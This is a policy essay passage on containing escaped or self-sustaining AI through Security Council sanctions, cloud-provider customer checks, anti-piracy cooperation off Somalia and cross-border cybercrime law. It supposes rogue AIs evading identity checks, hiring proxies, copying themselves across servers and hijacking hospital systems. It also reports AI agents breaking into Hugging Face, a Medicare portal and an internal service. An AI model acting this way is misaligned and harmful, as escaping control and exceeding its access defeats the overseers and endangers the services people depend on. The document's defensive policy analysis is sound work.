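Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice held that the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. It struck down the EU regulation that carried out the Security Council's order, though it did not claim any power to overrule the Council itself. European governments therefore might be unable to obey both the Council and their own court. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze. He won again in 2013, when the court found that the EU had produced no evidence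 for the allegations against him.

The Council had already responded in December 2009 by creating an ombudsperson to review requests from people who want to leave the al-Qaida list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep the name or one member refers the case to the full Council. The ombudsperson recommended Kadi's removal, and he came off the list in October 2012, eleven years after he went on it. Most requests that the ombudsperson has decided have succeeded, which suggests that many of the early listings rested on weak evidence. People on most of the UN's other sanctions lists still have no comparable review.

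### A resolution on rogue AI, clause by clause

Universal duties would be particularly useful against an AI that can move. If thirty countries banned the hosting of rogue AI, a copy could rent its next server in a thirty-first. A resolution modelled on 1373 might contain these clauses:

| Duty in Resolution 1373 | Equivalent for rogue AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criminalize financing | Make it a crime to supply money, compute or accounts to an AI while knowing that it is uncontrolled | Most suppliers will not know |
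| Freeze assets without delay | Freeze its bank accounts, digital wallets and prepaid computing credit | The accounts will be in the name of a person or company |
| Deny safe haven | Isolate its servers and preserve the evidence, after a warning backed by proof | The host may dispute the proof |
| Control borders and identity papers | Require cloud providers to verify their customers | An AI can use false or borrowed identities |
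| Warn and assist other states | Make developers and cloud companies report incidents, and pass the warnings on | Governments know only what companies notice |
| Report within 90 days | Report on the new laws, and admit inspectors | A poor report costs nothing |

The Council would need to define "uncontrolled". If it left the word undefined, as it did with terrorism, a government could apply it to a chatbot run by exiles abroad that answers questions the government wants to suppress. A government could also apply it to any open-weight model, since anyone can download such a model and no one can recall all the copies, and so treat an ordinary company that hosts one as a criminal.

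A narrower definition might cover an AI system that is running and that no identifiable person or organization can switch off. It would exclude the exiles' chatbot, since the exiles can turn off their server, and a model that is only posted for public download, since it isn't running. This definition leaves a loophole, because an AI could pay someone to pose as its operator. The drafters could close most of that loophole by requiring the supposed operator to prove control by stopping the system for an hour.

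The Kadi judgments bear mainly on the freezing clause. An investigator who mistakes a small company's account for an AI's could stop the company from paying its staff. But a hearing beforehand would give an AI time to move the money. One solution would be to let officials freeze an account at once for perhaps three days. A judge would then have to see the evidence, and the account holder could reply to it. European courts would be much more likely to accept that than another freeze imposed without giving reasons.

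A freeze would also be incomplete. Issuers of some digital currencies pegged to the dollar can block individual wallets. Nobody can do that with bitcoin, although exchanges can refuse to convert it into ordinary money.

### Making cloud providers check their customers

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and the clause on cloud providers would apply the same rule to computing power. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to collect the name, address, payment details and internet addresses of foreign customers, verify their identity, and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finishing the rule.

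Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two AI policy researchers, proposed in 2023 that compute providers check customers who rent enough chips to develop the most advanced models, as a way to oversee training. An escaped copy of a finished model needs only a tiny fraction of those chips to run, so a threshold set for training would miss it. A threshold low enough to catch the copy would also cover many ordinary businesses and universities.

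A study published in 2012 shows how such checks can fail. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted an anonymous company and sent more than 7,400 e-mails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards required the firms to ask for proof of identity, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper documents, and 22 percent asked for none at all. The researchers worked entirely by e-mail under invented names, which current AI agents could easily do. If a firm was stricter, an AI could hire a real person to show a passport.

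Strict checks also hurt legitimate customers. Banks that fear penalties often drop whole groups of customers, such as charities in war zones and companies that send migrants' earnings to Somalia, because investigating each one costs more than the business is worth. Cloud companies might similarly drop customers in poor countries. Customer checks also don't help if the AI breaks into a server instead of renting it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

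Checks would still slow an AI down and leave records for investigators, and they would be more useful if providers repeated them whenever an account showed unusual activity. American companies sell roughly three-fifths of the world's cloud computing, so a US law could achieve much of this without the Security Council.

### How the draft would work in the three cases

Most of these clauses would not apply to an AI with a known owner. OpenAI could switch off the agents that entered the Medicare portal, so they would not have met the narrow definition, and nobody was knowingly supporting an uncontrolled system. The clause on warnings would have helped Australia if it covered unauthorized break-ins as well as uncontrolled AI.

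The draft best fits the case where a rogue AI has no operator. A government warned about a server in its territory could not refuse to act on the grounds that it had never signed an AI treaty, and its police would already have the legal power to isolate the server. If a copy of the AI pays rent for its server, freezing its account might also stop it when the next bill falls due. States that lack the skills to investigate would need help, as they did with terrorism.

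The Council's sanctions process would be far too slow against a self-sustaining AI. Members of the 1267 committee now have about ten working days to object to a name, because the earlier 48-hour limit led to too many mistakes. An AI could open new accounts in minutes. The Council could instead order states to act on a list that a technical body updates continuously, with a quick appeal for anyone listed wrongly. Governments would have to trust that body with the power to cut off a customer anywhere in the world. Even then, one large country that did not enforce the order could shelter enough copies of the AI to replace those shut down elsewhere, much as Islamic State funded its war from territory that regulators could not reach.

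### The votes in the Security Council

The Council has discussed AI repeatedly. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three meetings between July 2023 and April 2025, none with a vote. Four members issued a joint statement at the end of 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. On 23 September 2026, France convened the first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

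France argued at that meeting that the subject belongs to the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States had made the same objection a year earlier, according to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025).

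China's position leaves a little more room for UN action. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN the main channel for governing technology. But he warned against stretching the idea of national security and using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty. China also promotes open-source models, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) notes, so it would have a strong reason to veto a definition that covered them.

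The United States sponsored Resolution 1373. It had just suffered the September 11 attacks, its laws already met most of the requirements, and most of the work fell to other countries. Russia and China also had reasons to agree, because they were fighting groups at home that they called terrorists. A similar resolution on AI would be more likely to pass if it focused on those who host or fund an escaped system and did not cover AI development. But the leading cloud companies are American, so the United States would have to do much more of the work than it did under Resolution 1373.

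A disaster could change these calculations. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that crises briefly weaken vetoes, and that governments should have agreements drafted in advance. The history of Resolution 1373 supports this argument, because the Council could act within seventeen days partly by borrowing from an existing treaty. In its haste, the Council also omitted human rights language and a right of review, which it spent the next decade adding. A text prepared before an emergency could include both from the start. Wilkinson and colleagues expect cooperation to be easiest when a crisis harms all the major powers about equally. If an American company's AI damaged only China, the two governments might well spend the first weeks arguing about blame.

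### What people have actually proposed

No one appears to have put a binding resolution of this kind before the Council. Speakers at the September meeting proposed narrower measures. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed limited agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Cleobury's *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023) had earlier suggested, for military AI, that the Council endorse states' promises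 to keep humans responsible for decisions, which would have given the promises more weight without imposing duties on anyone else.

More of the detailed plans resemble FATF. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) proposes an organization that would certify whether a country's AI rules and enforcement meet common standards. Members would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell them specialized chips. A few large economies could start without waiting for the rest. *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* (Shankar) also recommends FATF as a precedent for the G7's work on AI.

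Other proposals rely on chips alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would deny the most advanced chips to states that do not join a "Secure Chips Agreement". The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also keep AI chips from non-parties, but its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests raising penalties in steps, starting with compulsory repairs and closer monitoring, then loss of certification, and finally export controls and exclusion from shared computing power.

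These plans include a penalty for states that do nothing, which the Counter-Terrorism Committee lacked. They are aimed mostly at how countries develop and regulate AI, but members could apply the same pressure to a country whose cloud companies rent servers to anyone who pays. This pressure would work well on a small country that wants foreign chips and customers. The United States would have little to fear from losing access to advanced chips, since its companies design most of them, and China is building its own chip industry partly to escape such pressure.

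Britain may test how far the two countries will accept common rules. Ed Miliband, its foreign secretary, told the Council that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both countries and works by consensus, so Britain would need to persuade Washington to accept the kind of common rules it had just rejected in another forum.

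## How navies and shipping companies suppressed piracy off Somalia

The governments that could not agree on common rules for AI in 2026 had earlier worked together against piracy. From late 2008, all five permanent members of the Security Council sent warships to the waters off Somalia, and more than 40 countries took part in military operations, according to C4ADS (2013). Pirates hijacked 49 ships there in 2010. In 2013 they attacked seven ships and captured none, according to EUNAVFOR (2014), the European Union's naval force.

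### The scale of the problem

Somalia had lacked an effective central government since 1991, so pirates could anchor a stolen ship off its coast for months. They usually attacked from skiffs, small fast boats often launched from a larger captured vessel, and climbed aboard with ladders. They then held the crew until the owner paid a ransom. In April 2011, Greek owners paid $13.5 million for the tanker *Irene*, reportedly a record (The World, 2017).

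| Year | Attacks (IMB) | Attacks (EU) | Hijackings (IMB) | Hostages taken (IMB) | Ransoms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 | No count | 42 | 815 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2009 | 217 | 163 | 47 | 867 | $177 million | No estimate |
| 2010 | 219 | 174 | 49 | 1,016 | $238 million | $7–12 billion |
| 2011 | 237 | 176 | 28 | 470 | $160 million | $6.6–6.9 billion |
| 2012 | 75 | 34 | 14 | 250 | $32 million | $5.7–6.1 billion |

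The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), an industry body, collects reports from ships. ICC's *Piracy falls in 2012* (2013) gives the IMB's counts of attacks and hijackings for the last two years. The EU counts come from EUNAVFOR (2012), except those for 2012, which come from Bruxelles2's *0 boat hacked off Somalia in 2013. Hope it lasts!* (2013). The ransom and cost figures are estimates by the One Earth Future Foundation, an American charity. Shinn's *The Cost of Somali Piracy* (2012) reports the foundation's cost estimates for 2010 and 2011, and Bellish's *The Economic Cost of Somali Piracy, 2012* (2013) reports those for 2012.

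All the counts show a steep fall in 2012, but they disagree about the number of attacks. NATO counted only 147 in 2011, according to gCaptain's *Somali Pirates Are Having a Bad Year* (2012), probably because it distinguished attacks from suspicious approaches differently. The ransom figures are less certain because shipowners rarely say what they paid. The foundation's estimates for 2009 to 2012 add up to about $600 million, but *Pirate Trails tracks dirty money resulting from piracy* (2013), from the UN's crime office, UNODC, puts the total for the longer period of 2005 to 2012 at between $339 million and $413 million.

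Ransoms made up only about 2 percent of the cost of piracy in 2011. Most of the money went on guards, equipment, warships, insurance and fuel for faster sailing, and the shipping industry paid more than four-fifths of the total. World Bank economists put the cost much higher, at about $18 billion a year, because they estimated how much piracy raised the cost of trade instead of adding up what companies and navies spent.

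### Permission to enter Somali waters

Foreign warships could already seize pirates on the high seas but could not follow them into Somalia's territorial sea without permission. The Security Council removed that obstacle in three steps during 2008, each time under Chapter VII:

- Resolution 1816, in June, let states that cooperated with Somalia's transitional government enter its waters for six months and use "all necessary means" against piracy and armed robbery at sea.
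- Resolution 1846, in early December, extended this by a year. It also pointed states to a 1988 treaty that requires its parties to make hijacking a ship a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects.
- Resolution 1851, two weeks later, allowed operations on land and encouraged states to set up a forum for coordination.

The transitional government controlled little of the country, but its consent mattered politically. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1816 unanimously and with Somalia's agreement (United Nations, 2008). The Somali government also had to notify the UN secretary-general in advance of which states it was working with, so a navy could not enter Somali waters under the resolution without the government's cooperation.

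Some Council members still worried about the precedent. Indonesia, which has busy straits and piracy in its own waters, did not want foreign warships to claim a similar right there. The resolutions therefore apply only to Somalia and declare that they do not establish customary international law. A government that needs foreign help against a rogue AI on its servers, or the governments voting on its request, could ask for the same clause.

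The navies made little use of the power to act on land. In May 2012 EU helicopters destroyed pirates' boats and fuel on a beach, the coalition's first strike ashore. The Council kept renewing the authorization until it lapsed in March 2022, after Somalia declined to support a longer extension.

### Coordination without a common commander

Three multinational missions patrolled the waters off Somalia: the EU's Operation Atalanta, NATO's Operation Ocean Shield, and Combined Task Force 151, part of an American-led partnership based in Bahrain. China, India, Russia, Japan and South Korea sent ships under their own command. The deployment was the Chinese navy's first such mission so far from home in modern times.

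Nobody commanded all these ships. Officers met in Bahrain, monthly at first, to compare plans and agree who would patrol where. These meetings, called SHADE (Shared Awareness and Deconfliction), had no authority over any navy. Between meetings, ships exchanged messages over Mercury, an unclassified internet chat system. A Chinese captain could report a skiff to a European one without either navy opening its military network to the other.

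EUNAVFOR's area of operations covered two million square nautical miles, far too much to patrol, so in 2009 the navies concentrated on a recommended transit corridor through the Gulf of Aden, which some 23,000 ships crossed each year. The corridor was about 490 nautical miles long and had one lane in each direction. Each warship patrolled one section. Slow merchant ships entered earlier than fast ones so that all would pass the most dangerous stretch together at night, when pirates seldom attacked.

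China, India and some other countries preferred to escort convoys. From 2012, China, India and Japan coordinated their convoy timetables so that shipping companies could choose from more evenly spaced departures.

Governments discussed policy in the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia, which first met in January 2009, within a month of Resolution 1851. It had no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Working groups dealt with naval coordination, law, the shipping industry, public information and, later, the pirates' finances. States joined because they had ships, money or courts to offer, and more than 60 eventually took part. The group could not bind its members, but it could act without waiting for them to ratify anything.

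An attack on the bulk carrier *Golden Arsenal* on 1 July 2026, which EUNAVFOR's *OPERATION ATALANTA COORDINATES MULTINATIONAL RESPONSE TO PIRATE ATTACK ON MV GOLDEN ARSENAL* describes, shows how the system works in practice:

1. The shipping company told the EU's maritime security center that men with assault rifles and grenade launchers had attacked. The crew had stopped the ship, sent a distress alert and locked themselves in the citadel, a fortified room.
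2. The center contacted the American-led partnership, the South Korean and Indian navies, and authorities in the region.
3. A South Korean warship headed for the ship. An Indian warship followed with a helicopter and a boarding team.
4. The Indian team boarded, found that the pirates had gone, and let the crew out unharmed.

### How ships protected themselves

Shipping associations, with advice from the navies, wrote voluntary rules called Best Management Practices. The fourth edition, from August 2011, recommended that companies register each voyage with the EU's center, report the ship's position regularly and make the ship hard to board. Crews posted extra lookouts, strung razor wire along the sides and sailed fast. At the time, pirates were not known to have boarded any ship moving faster than 18 knots.

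If pirates got aboard, the crew could disable the engines, so the pirates couldn't sail the ship to Somalia, and retreat to the citadel. A good citadel has its own radio. Retreating only delayed the pirates, and navies were reluctant to storm a ship unless every crew member was inside the citadel. In September 2026, the crew of the *Glamor* stopped the ship and shut down all its systems before hiding. EU ships turned towards it, a Japanese aircraft flew low overhead, and the pirates left, according to EUNAVFOR's *RESOLUTION OF A PIRACY INCIDENT IN THE GULF OF ADEN* (2026).

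Many companies also hired armed guards. Bellish estimates that about 30 percent of ships carried them in 2011 and at least 50 percent in 2012. Insurers encouraged this by charging guarded ships less. The industry often pointed out that pirates had never captured a ship with armed guards on board.

Guards could also shoot the wrong people. In February 2012, Italian marines protecting the tanker *Enrica Lexie* killed two Indian fishermen after mistaking them for pirates. India and Italy argued for years over which country could try the marines.

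### What happened to captured pirates

Jack Lang, a UN adviser on piracy, estimated in January 2011 that navies released more than nine in ten of the pirates they caught. The frigate that caught them might be thousands of miles from home, and its government seldom wanted to try them or risk an asylum claim afterwards.

Agreements with countries in the region let navies transfer suspects there for trial. A warship's crew collected evidence and sent it to prosecutors in, for example, Kenya. If the prosecutors accepted the case, the navy handed over the suspects and later sent its sailors to testify. Kenya made such agreements with Britain, the United States and the EU in 2008 and 2009. The EU's agreement ruled out the death penalty and provided for checks on how Kenya treated the prisoners.

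Kenya ended the agreements in 2010, complaining that its courts and prisons were overloaded and that its partners had not helped enough, though it still took some suspects case by case. Seychelles, where pirates were hurting tourism and tuna fishing, had agreed in late 2009 to take suspects. Mauritius followed in 2011 but did not receive any suspects until January 2013. A UN trust fund helped pay for trials. Small countries like Seychelles would soon have run out of cells if the UN had not improved prisons in northern Somalia so that convicts could serve their sentences there.

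Between 2009 and May 2026, the EU force handed over 177 suspects, and courts convicted 145 of them, according to EUNAVFOR's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026). The conviction rate is high partly because navies had little reason to transfer suspects when the evidence was weak. Trials and the resulting prison terms cost about $15 million in 2012, compared with $1.09 billion for military operations.

### Why attacks fell after 2011

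Somali piracy began to decline suddenly in the second half of 2011, and any explanation has to fit that timing. EUNAVFOR recorded that pirates took 19 ships in the first half of the year and six in the second, and called the drop in their success "unexpected".

Naval patrols do not explain the timing of the decline in piracy very well, because the three missions had already been at sea for about two years when it began. The EU force's count of disrupted pirate groups rose from 14 in 2009 to 65 in 2010, but pirates captured as many ships as before. Patrols did change where pirates attacked. In NATO's data for 2012, pirate activity was lowest in the Gulf of Aden, where most of the warships were. The navies had also become more aggressive towards the pirates' mother ships, and the International Maritime Bureau credits this with part of the decline.

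The spread of armed guards in 2011 and 2012 better matches the timing of the drop in hijackings. About half of all ships still had no guards, but pirates in a skiff could not easily tell which ones, so guards may have protected other ships too. Speed seems to have mattered less, since hijackings halved in 2012 even though companies spent $1.17 billion less on fast sailing than in 2011. Some companies may have slowed their ships because they now had guards.

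The effect of trials is the hardest to judge. A young man considering joining a pirate crew in 2011 probably knew more pirates whom navies had released than pirates in prison. But courts eventually tried more than 1,200 suspects, a large number given that piracy employed perhaps a few thousand people.

Changes in Somalia mostly came too late to have started the decline. The maritime police of Puntland, a semi-autonomous region in the north, freed the crew of the *Iceberg 1* in December 2012 after nearly three years in captivity. Mohamed Abdi Hassan, one of the best-known pirate leaders, announced his retirement a month later. But pirates needed a safe place to anchor and local people to feed the hostages, so conditions ashore probably affected whether piracy could recover. The World Bank argued in 2013 that navies and police could not defeat piracy alone and that the solution was mainly political.

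Governments and shipping companies introduced most of these measures within a few years of each other, so their effects cannot be cleanly separated. Most plausibly, guards and better-protected ships made each attack less likely to succeed, while navies limited the time pirates had to carry it out. The investors ashore who paid for boats and fuel would then have had less reason to finance another trip.

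### The return of the pirates

Marcel Arsenault, the founder of One Earth Future, warned in a letter at the front of Bellish's report that "suppressing piracy and solving piracy are very different things". By the foundation's count, 99.4 percent of the money in 2012 went to keeping pirates away from ships, and 0.6 percent to longer-term measures such as courts and Somali institutions.

The protection did not last. NATO ended its mission in 2016, and at the start of 2023 the shipping industry stopped listing the Indian Ocean as a high-risk area. That December, pirates captured the bulk carrier *Ruen*, the first large merchant ship they had hijacked since 2017. Indian commandos retook it three months later. By then the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, were firing missiles at ships in the Red Sea, and navies had sent vessels there.

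MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) reports that the IMB recorded eight incidents off Somalia in 2024 and five in 2025. From January to September 2026, Somali pirates attacked 15 ships and hijacked eight, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026). That is still a small fraction of the 237 attacks in 2011. Bloomberg's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026) links the rise to two regional conflicts that left fewer warships available. The timing supports the view that patrols reduce piracy, although shipping companies may also have become less careful.

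EUNAVFOR's *UPDATE ON THE PIRACY INCIDENTS OFF THE NORTHERN COAST OF SOMALIA* (2026) describes five of the year's hijackings, which ended in different ways. Puntland's police stormed the tanker *Sibu 1*, arrested up to 21 suspects and found the whole crew safe. Four days later they stormed the *Honour 25*, and five of its crew died. Pirates ran the *Eureka* aground and left it. Pirates also abandoned the *Sward*, after a ransom was paid, according to security sources in allAfrica's *Somali Pirates Release Hijacked Ship and Crew* (2026). Officials in Puntland and the federal government disagree about whether money or military pressure freed the captured ships.

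Pirates were still holding the fifth ship, the tanker *Asana*, at the end of November, more than four months after they took it (Schuler 2026, *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe*). In October the tanker was in Somali territorial waters, where the Council's old authorization no longer applies. On 28 November six pirates boarded the container ship *Marsa Virgo*. The crew hid in the citadel, and the pirates left for reasons the authorities have not disclosed.

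### Why rivals cooperated, and whether they would against AI

China and the United States did not trust each other in 2009 either, but the circumstances made cooperation easy. Both depended on trade through the Gulf of Aden, and Somalia agreed to the operation. The pirates had rifles and small boats, so no navy risked serious losses by taking part. No major power wanted anything the pirates had or stood to gain by protecting them. China also had a competitive reason to take part, because its navy gained experience far from home.

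| Condition | Known owner | No operator | Self-sustaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared losses | Seldom, as most attacks hurt a few victims | Depends on what it attacks | Likely, if it takes over computers worldwide |
| Weak enemy | Yes, since the owner can switch it off | Probably, while there are few copies | No |
| Consent of the host state | Uncertain if the state wants to protect the company | Likely, if it believes the evidence | Needed from many states, including rivals |
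| Little to gain from the enemy | No, the model is valuable | Doubtful, as the copy is worth keeping | Doubtful, for the same reason |

The last condition is the biggest difference from piracy, because nobody had reasons to spare pirates comparable to those a government might have for sparing a rogue AI. If a copy of a leading American model turned up on a Chinese server, Chinese developers could learn a great deal from its weights, so Beijing might want to study the copy before deleting it. Washington would probably assume that it had done so even if it had not. A government might also tolerate an AI that was doing more damage to its rival than to its own country.

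A multinational force would add little when a known company owns the AI, because the company can stop it. The Somali arrangements look more useful against a copy that no one operates. Technical staff from cloud companies and national cybersecurity agencies could hold meetings like SHADE, agree who searches which networks, and report what they find over a shared unclassified channel. They would not need a treaty or a common commander, and each country would search only its own networks. Ideally, the meetings would start before an emergency, so that the staff already know one another.

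If the AI could sustain itself, the shared danger would be greater, but cooperation would also be harder, because a country that did not look for copies of the AI could undo everyone else's work. Off Somalia, by contrast, a country that sent no ships left the others with only slightly more work.

### Convoys, corridors and citadels in computer networks

The closest equivalent to the transit corridor would be a few closely watched gateways through which hospitals, power companies and banks connect to the internet. Defenders are scarce, like warships, and could concentrate on those gateways. However, an AI can look for another way in, whereas ships had to pass through the Gulf of Aden. The AI might also attack targets outside the protected group, much as pirates moved into the open ocean once warships filled the Gulf.

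The equivalent of a convoy would be a group of small organizations that share one security provider. A rural hospital cannot afford specialists to watch its network all night, but fifty hospitals can if they split the bill. The drawback is that an AI that broke into the shared provider might reach all fifty hospitals, whereas pirates who slipped past an escort could take one ship.

The best-practice rules for ships are probably the easiest measure to apply to AI. A data center could register an emergency contact with a national response center, report suspicious activity promptly, and limit what AI agents on its machines can reach. The equivalent of a ship's citadel would be a separate control system that let staff disconnect servers even if an intruder had taken over the main one. OpenAI's agents took over an internal service in July 2026, so developers need this protection against their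 own models too. As with ships, insurers could reward companies that follow the rules, without waiting for a law.

Companies would have to rely on these built-in defenses more than ships did. A lookout often had 15 minutes or more between spotting a skiff and the first pirate boarding, enough time for a nearby helicopter to arrive. An AI agent may need only minutes to get from a stolen password to a company's files, so human responders would usually come too late. The closest equivalent to an armed guard is therefore a defensive AI that is already on the network and can act at once. It could make the same kind of mistake as the marines on the *Enrica Lexie*, for example by attacking a hospital's server because a rogue AI had hijacked it. Companies could reduce that danger by allowing the defensive AI to block and isolate machines on their own networks, but not to attack machines on other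 networks.

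## How police gather evidence and take down criminal networks across borders

A hospital can protect itself by isolating an infected computer, but the attacker can try again from another server. Finding that server and shutting down the network behind it usually takes police in several countries. Police have become fairly good at breaking up criminals' networks of hijacked computers, but they are much slower at getting evidence from abroad, and they seldom catch hackers whose own government shelters them.

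### One request under the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organization for human rights and legal cooperation, drew up the Budapest Convention, but non-member countries can also join. The convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) from the Cybercrime Convention Committee, where the parties meet. They include the United States, Japan and Brazil, but not Russia, China or India. The convention's influence extends beyond its parties. By December 2025, the Council of Europe counted 134 states whose computer crime laws were in line with it, up from 70 in 2013.

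Suppose hackers break into a Brazilian hospital, and the police trace them to a rented server in the Netherlands. The hosting company may delete its logs within weeks. The convention gives Brazil three things to ask for:

1. **Preservation.** Brazil asks the Netherlands to make the company keep the relevant records for at least 60 days. The company does not hand anything over yet. The Netherlands can refuse on only a few grounds, for example if the offense is political or the request would harm Dutch security.
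2. **The next link in the chain.** If the records show that the hackers reached the Dutch server through a company in Japan, the Netherlands must quickly tell Brazil which company it was. Brazil can then send Japan a preservation request.
3. **Disclosure.** To get the records themselves, Brazil normally needs mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state collects evidence for another. Dutch officials check the request against Dutch law, obtain a court order if necessary, and send the evidence to Brazil.

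Urgent requests go through the 24/7 network, a list of officials other parties can reach at any hour. In November 2025, 81 parties had contact points, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025). Police run 68 of the contact points, prosecutors run 19, and only three are in cybersecurity agencies. Just Security points out that the network serves only the convention's parties and can be used only for law enforcement.

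Disclosure takes much longer than preservation. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) found that states normally took six to 24 months to answer a request, and that investigators abandoned many cases. Requests often arrived incomplete or badly translated, or concerned conduct that was not a crime in the other country. A few governments accepted requests only through diplomats. The figure is old, but the procedure has changed little. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025) still describes legal assistance as a system not originally designed for electronic evidence.

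Police avoid the procedure when they can. The Cybercrime Convention Committee estimated that police exchanged information informally 10 to 50 times as often as they used legal assistance, although courts often cannot accept information shared that way as evidence. This drawback would matter less with a rogue AI that has no operator, because there may be nobody to put on trial. But an informal request from abroad does not give police the power to make a company hand over a server's contents. It is quicker for the Dutch police to open their own investigation, which they can do because someone is using a Dutch server to commit a crime. They can then seize the server under Dutch law without waiting for Brazil's paperwork.

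### What the Second Additional Protocol changes

The convention's parties have agreed on a supplement that would remove some of these delays. It has been open for signature since May 2022. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists its tools, which include joint investigation teams and direct requests to the companies that register internet domain names. The most useful changes concern time:

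- Police could ask a foreign service provider directly for a customer's name, address and payment details. If it did not answer within 30 days, they could turn to its government.
- A government that received an order for such details would try to serve it on the company within 45 days. The company would then have 20 days to comply, or 45 days for records of who communicated with whom.
- In an emergency, the 24/7 contact points could obtain stored data without a formal request for legal assistance.

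An emergency means a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. An AI that had disabled a hospital's equipment would qualify. One that was quietly copying itself from server to server probably would not, although the data would be most useful at that stage.

The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and has four, from Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified it. The European Union has moved faster among its own members. Its rules on electronic evidence took effect in August 2026 (SigmaLive's *EU rules on electronic evidence in criminal investigations take effect*). They let a prosecutor in one member state send an order directly to a service provider in another, which has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Eight hours is still a long time when responding to an AI agent, but the shorter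 deadlines show how much of the usual delay comes from governments checking each other's requests.

### The UN convention and its critics

Russia was the only Council of Europe member that never signed the Budapest Convention. Its officials thought the convention infringed Russian sovereignty, and Russia proposed a global treaty instead. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia wanted to outlaw "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the resulting treaty mainly covers hacking and fraud. The UN General Assembly adopted it as the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024.

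At a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. By December 2026, 96 had signed, according to Propp (2026), *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The signatories include China, Russia, Britain and most EU members, but not the United States. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists three ratifications so far, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

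Human rights groups object mainly to the treaty's reach. It requires states to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. If insulting the president carries such a sentence in one country, its government could ask another country to identify an anonymous critic. Supporters reply that a state may refuse if it suspects political persecution. They can also point out that the Budapest Convention lets police seek electronic evidence of any crime, however minor.

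A country's right to refuse a request for data protects a critic whose data it holds if it wants to protect him, but not if the two governments are allies and both want him in jail. Such governments could already help each other without a treaty, however.

A second objection concerns security researchers, who find flaws by probing other people's systems. In 2024 Microsoft told the drafters that the wording on unauthorized access would criminalize practices that keep computers secure, according to TechCentral.ie. An American official acknowledged such concerns and answered that states should combine the convention with strong safeguards in their own laws. That answer is fair but incomplete, because the treaty lets states limit the offense to dishonest access but does not require them to. The researchers at risk include those who might be the first to find a copy of a rogue AI on someone else's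 server.

Many governments want the treaty anyway. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime attributes this to genuine opportunities, such as better cooperation for countries that have had little of it. India, which stayed out of the Budapest Convention, signed the treaty in September 2026.

Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider adding a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, before anyone has tried the convention in practice. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that would cover extremism and the criminal use of AI, and a Chinese one against deliberately spreading false information with AI. Britain, Norway and the EU want proof of a gap in existing law before they agree to new offenses. Anjum and Abdalla add that the convention is technologically neutral, so it can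 already cover crimes committed with AI.

For now, neither convention applies between the United States and China, because each country is outside one of them. They have a bilateral agreement on legal assistance, signed in 2000.

### Three takedowns

Criminals often work through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that follow their orders. Three well-known operations against botnets relied on quite different methods:

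| | Conficker | Gameover Zeus | Emotet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main action | February to April 2009 | May and June 2014 | January 2021 |
| Who acted | Microsoft, domain registries and security researchers | The FBI, Europol, police from about a dozen countries and security companies | Police from eight countries, with Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agency for prosecutors |
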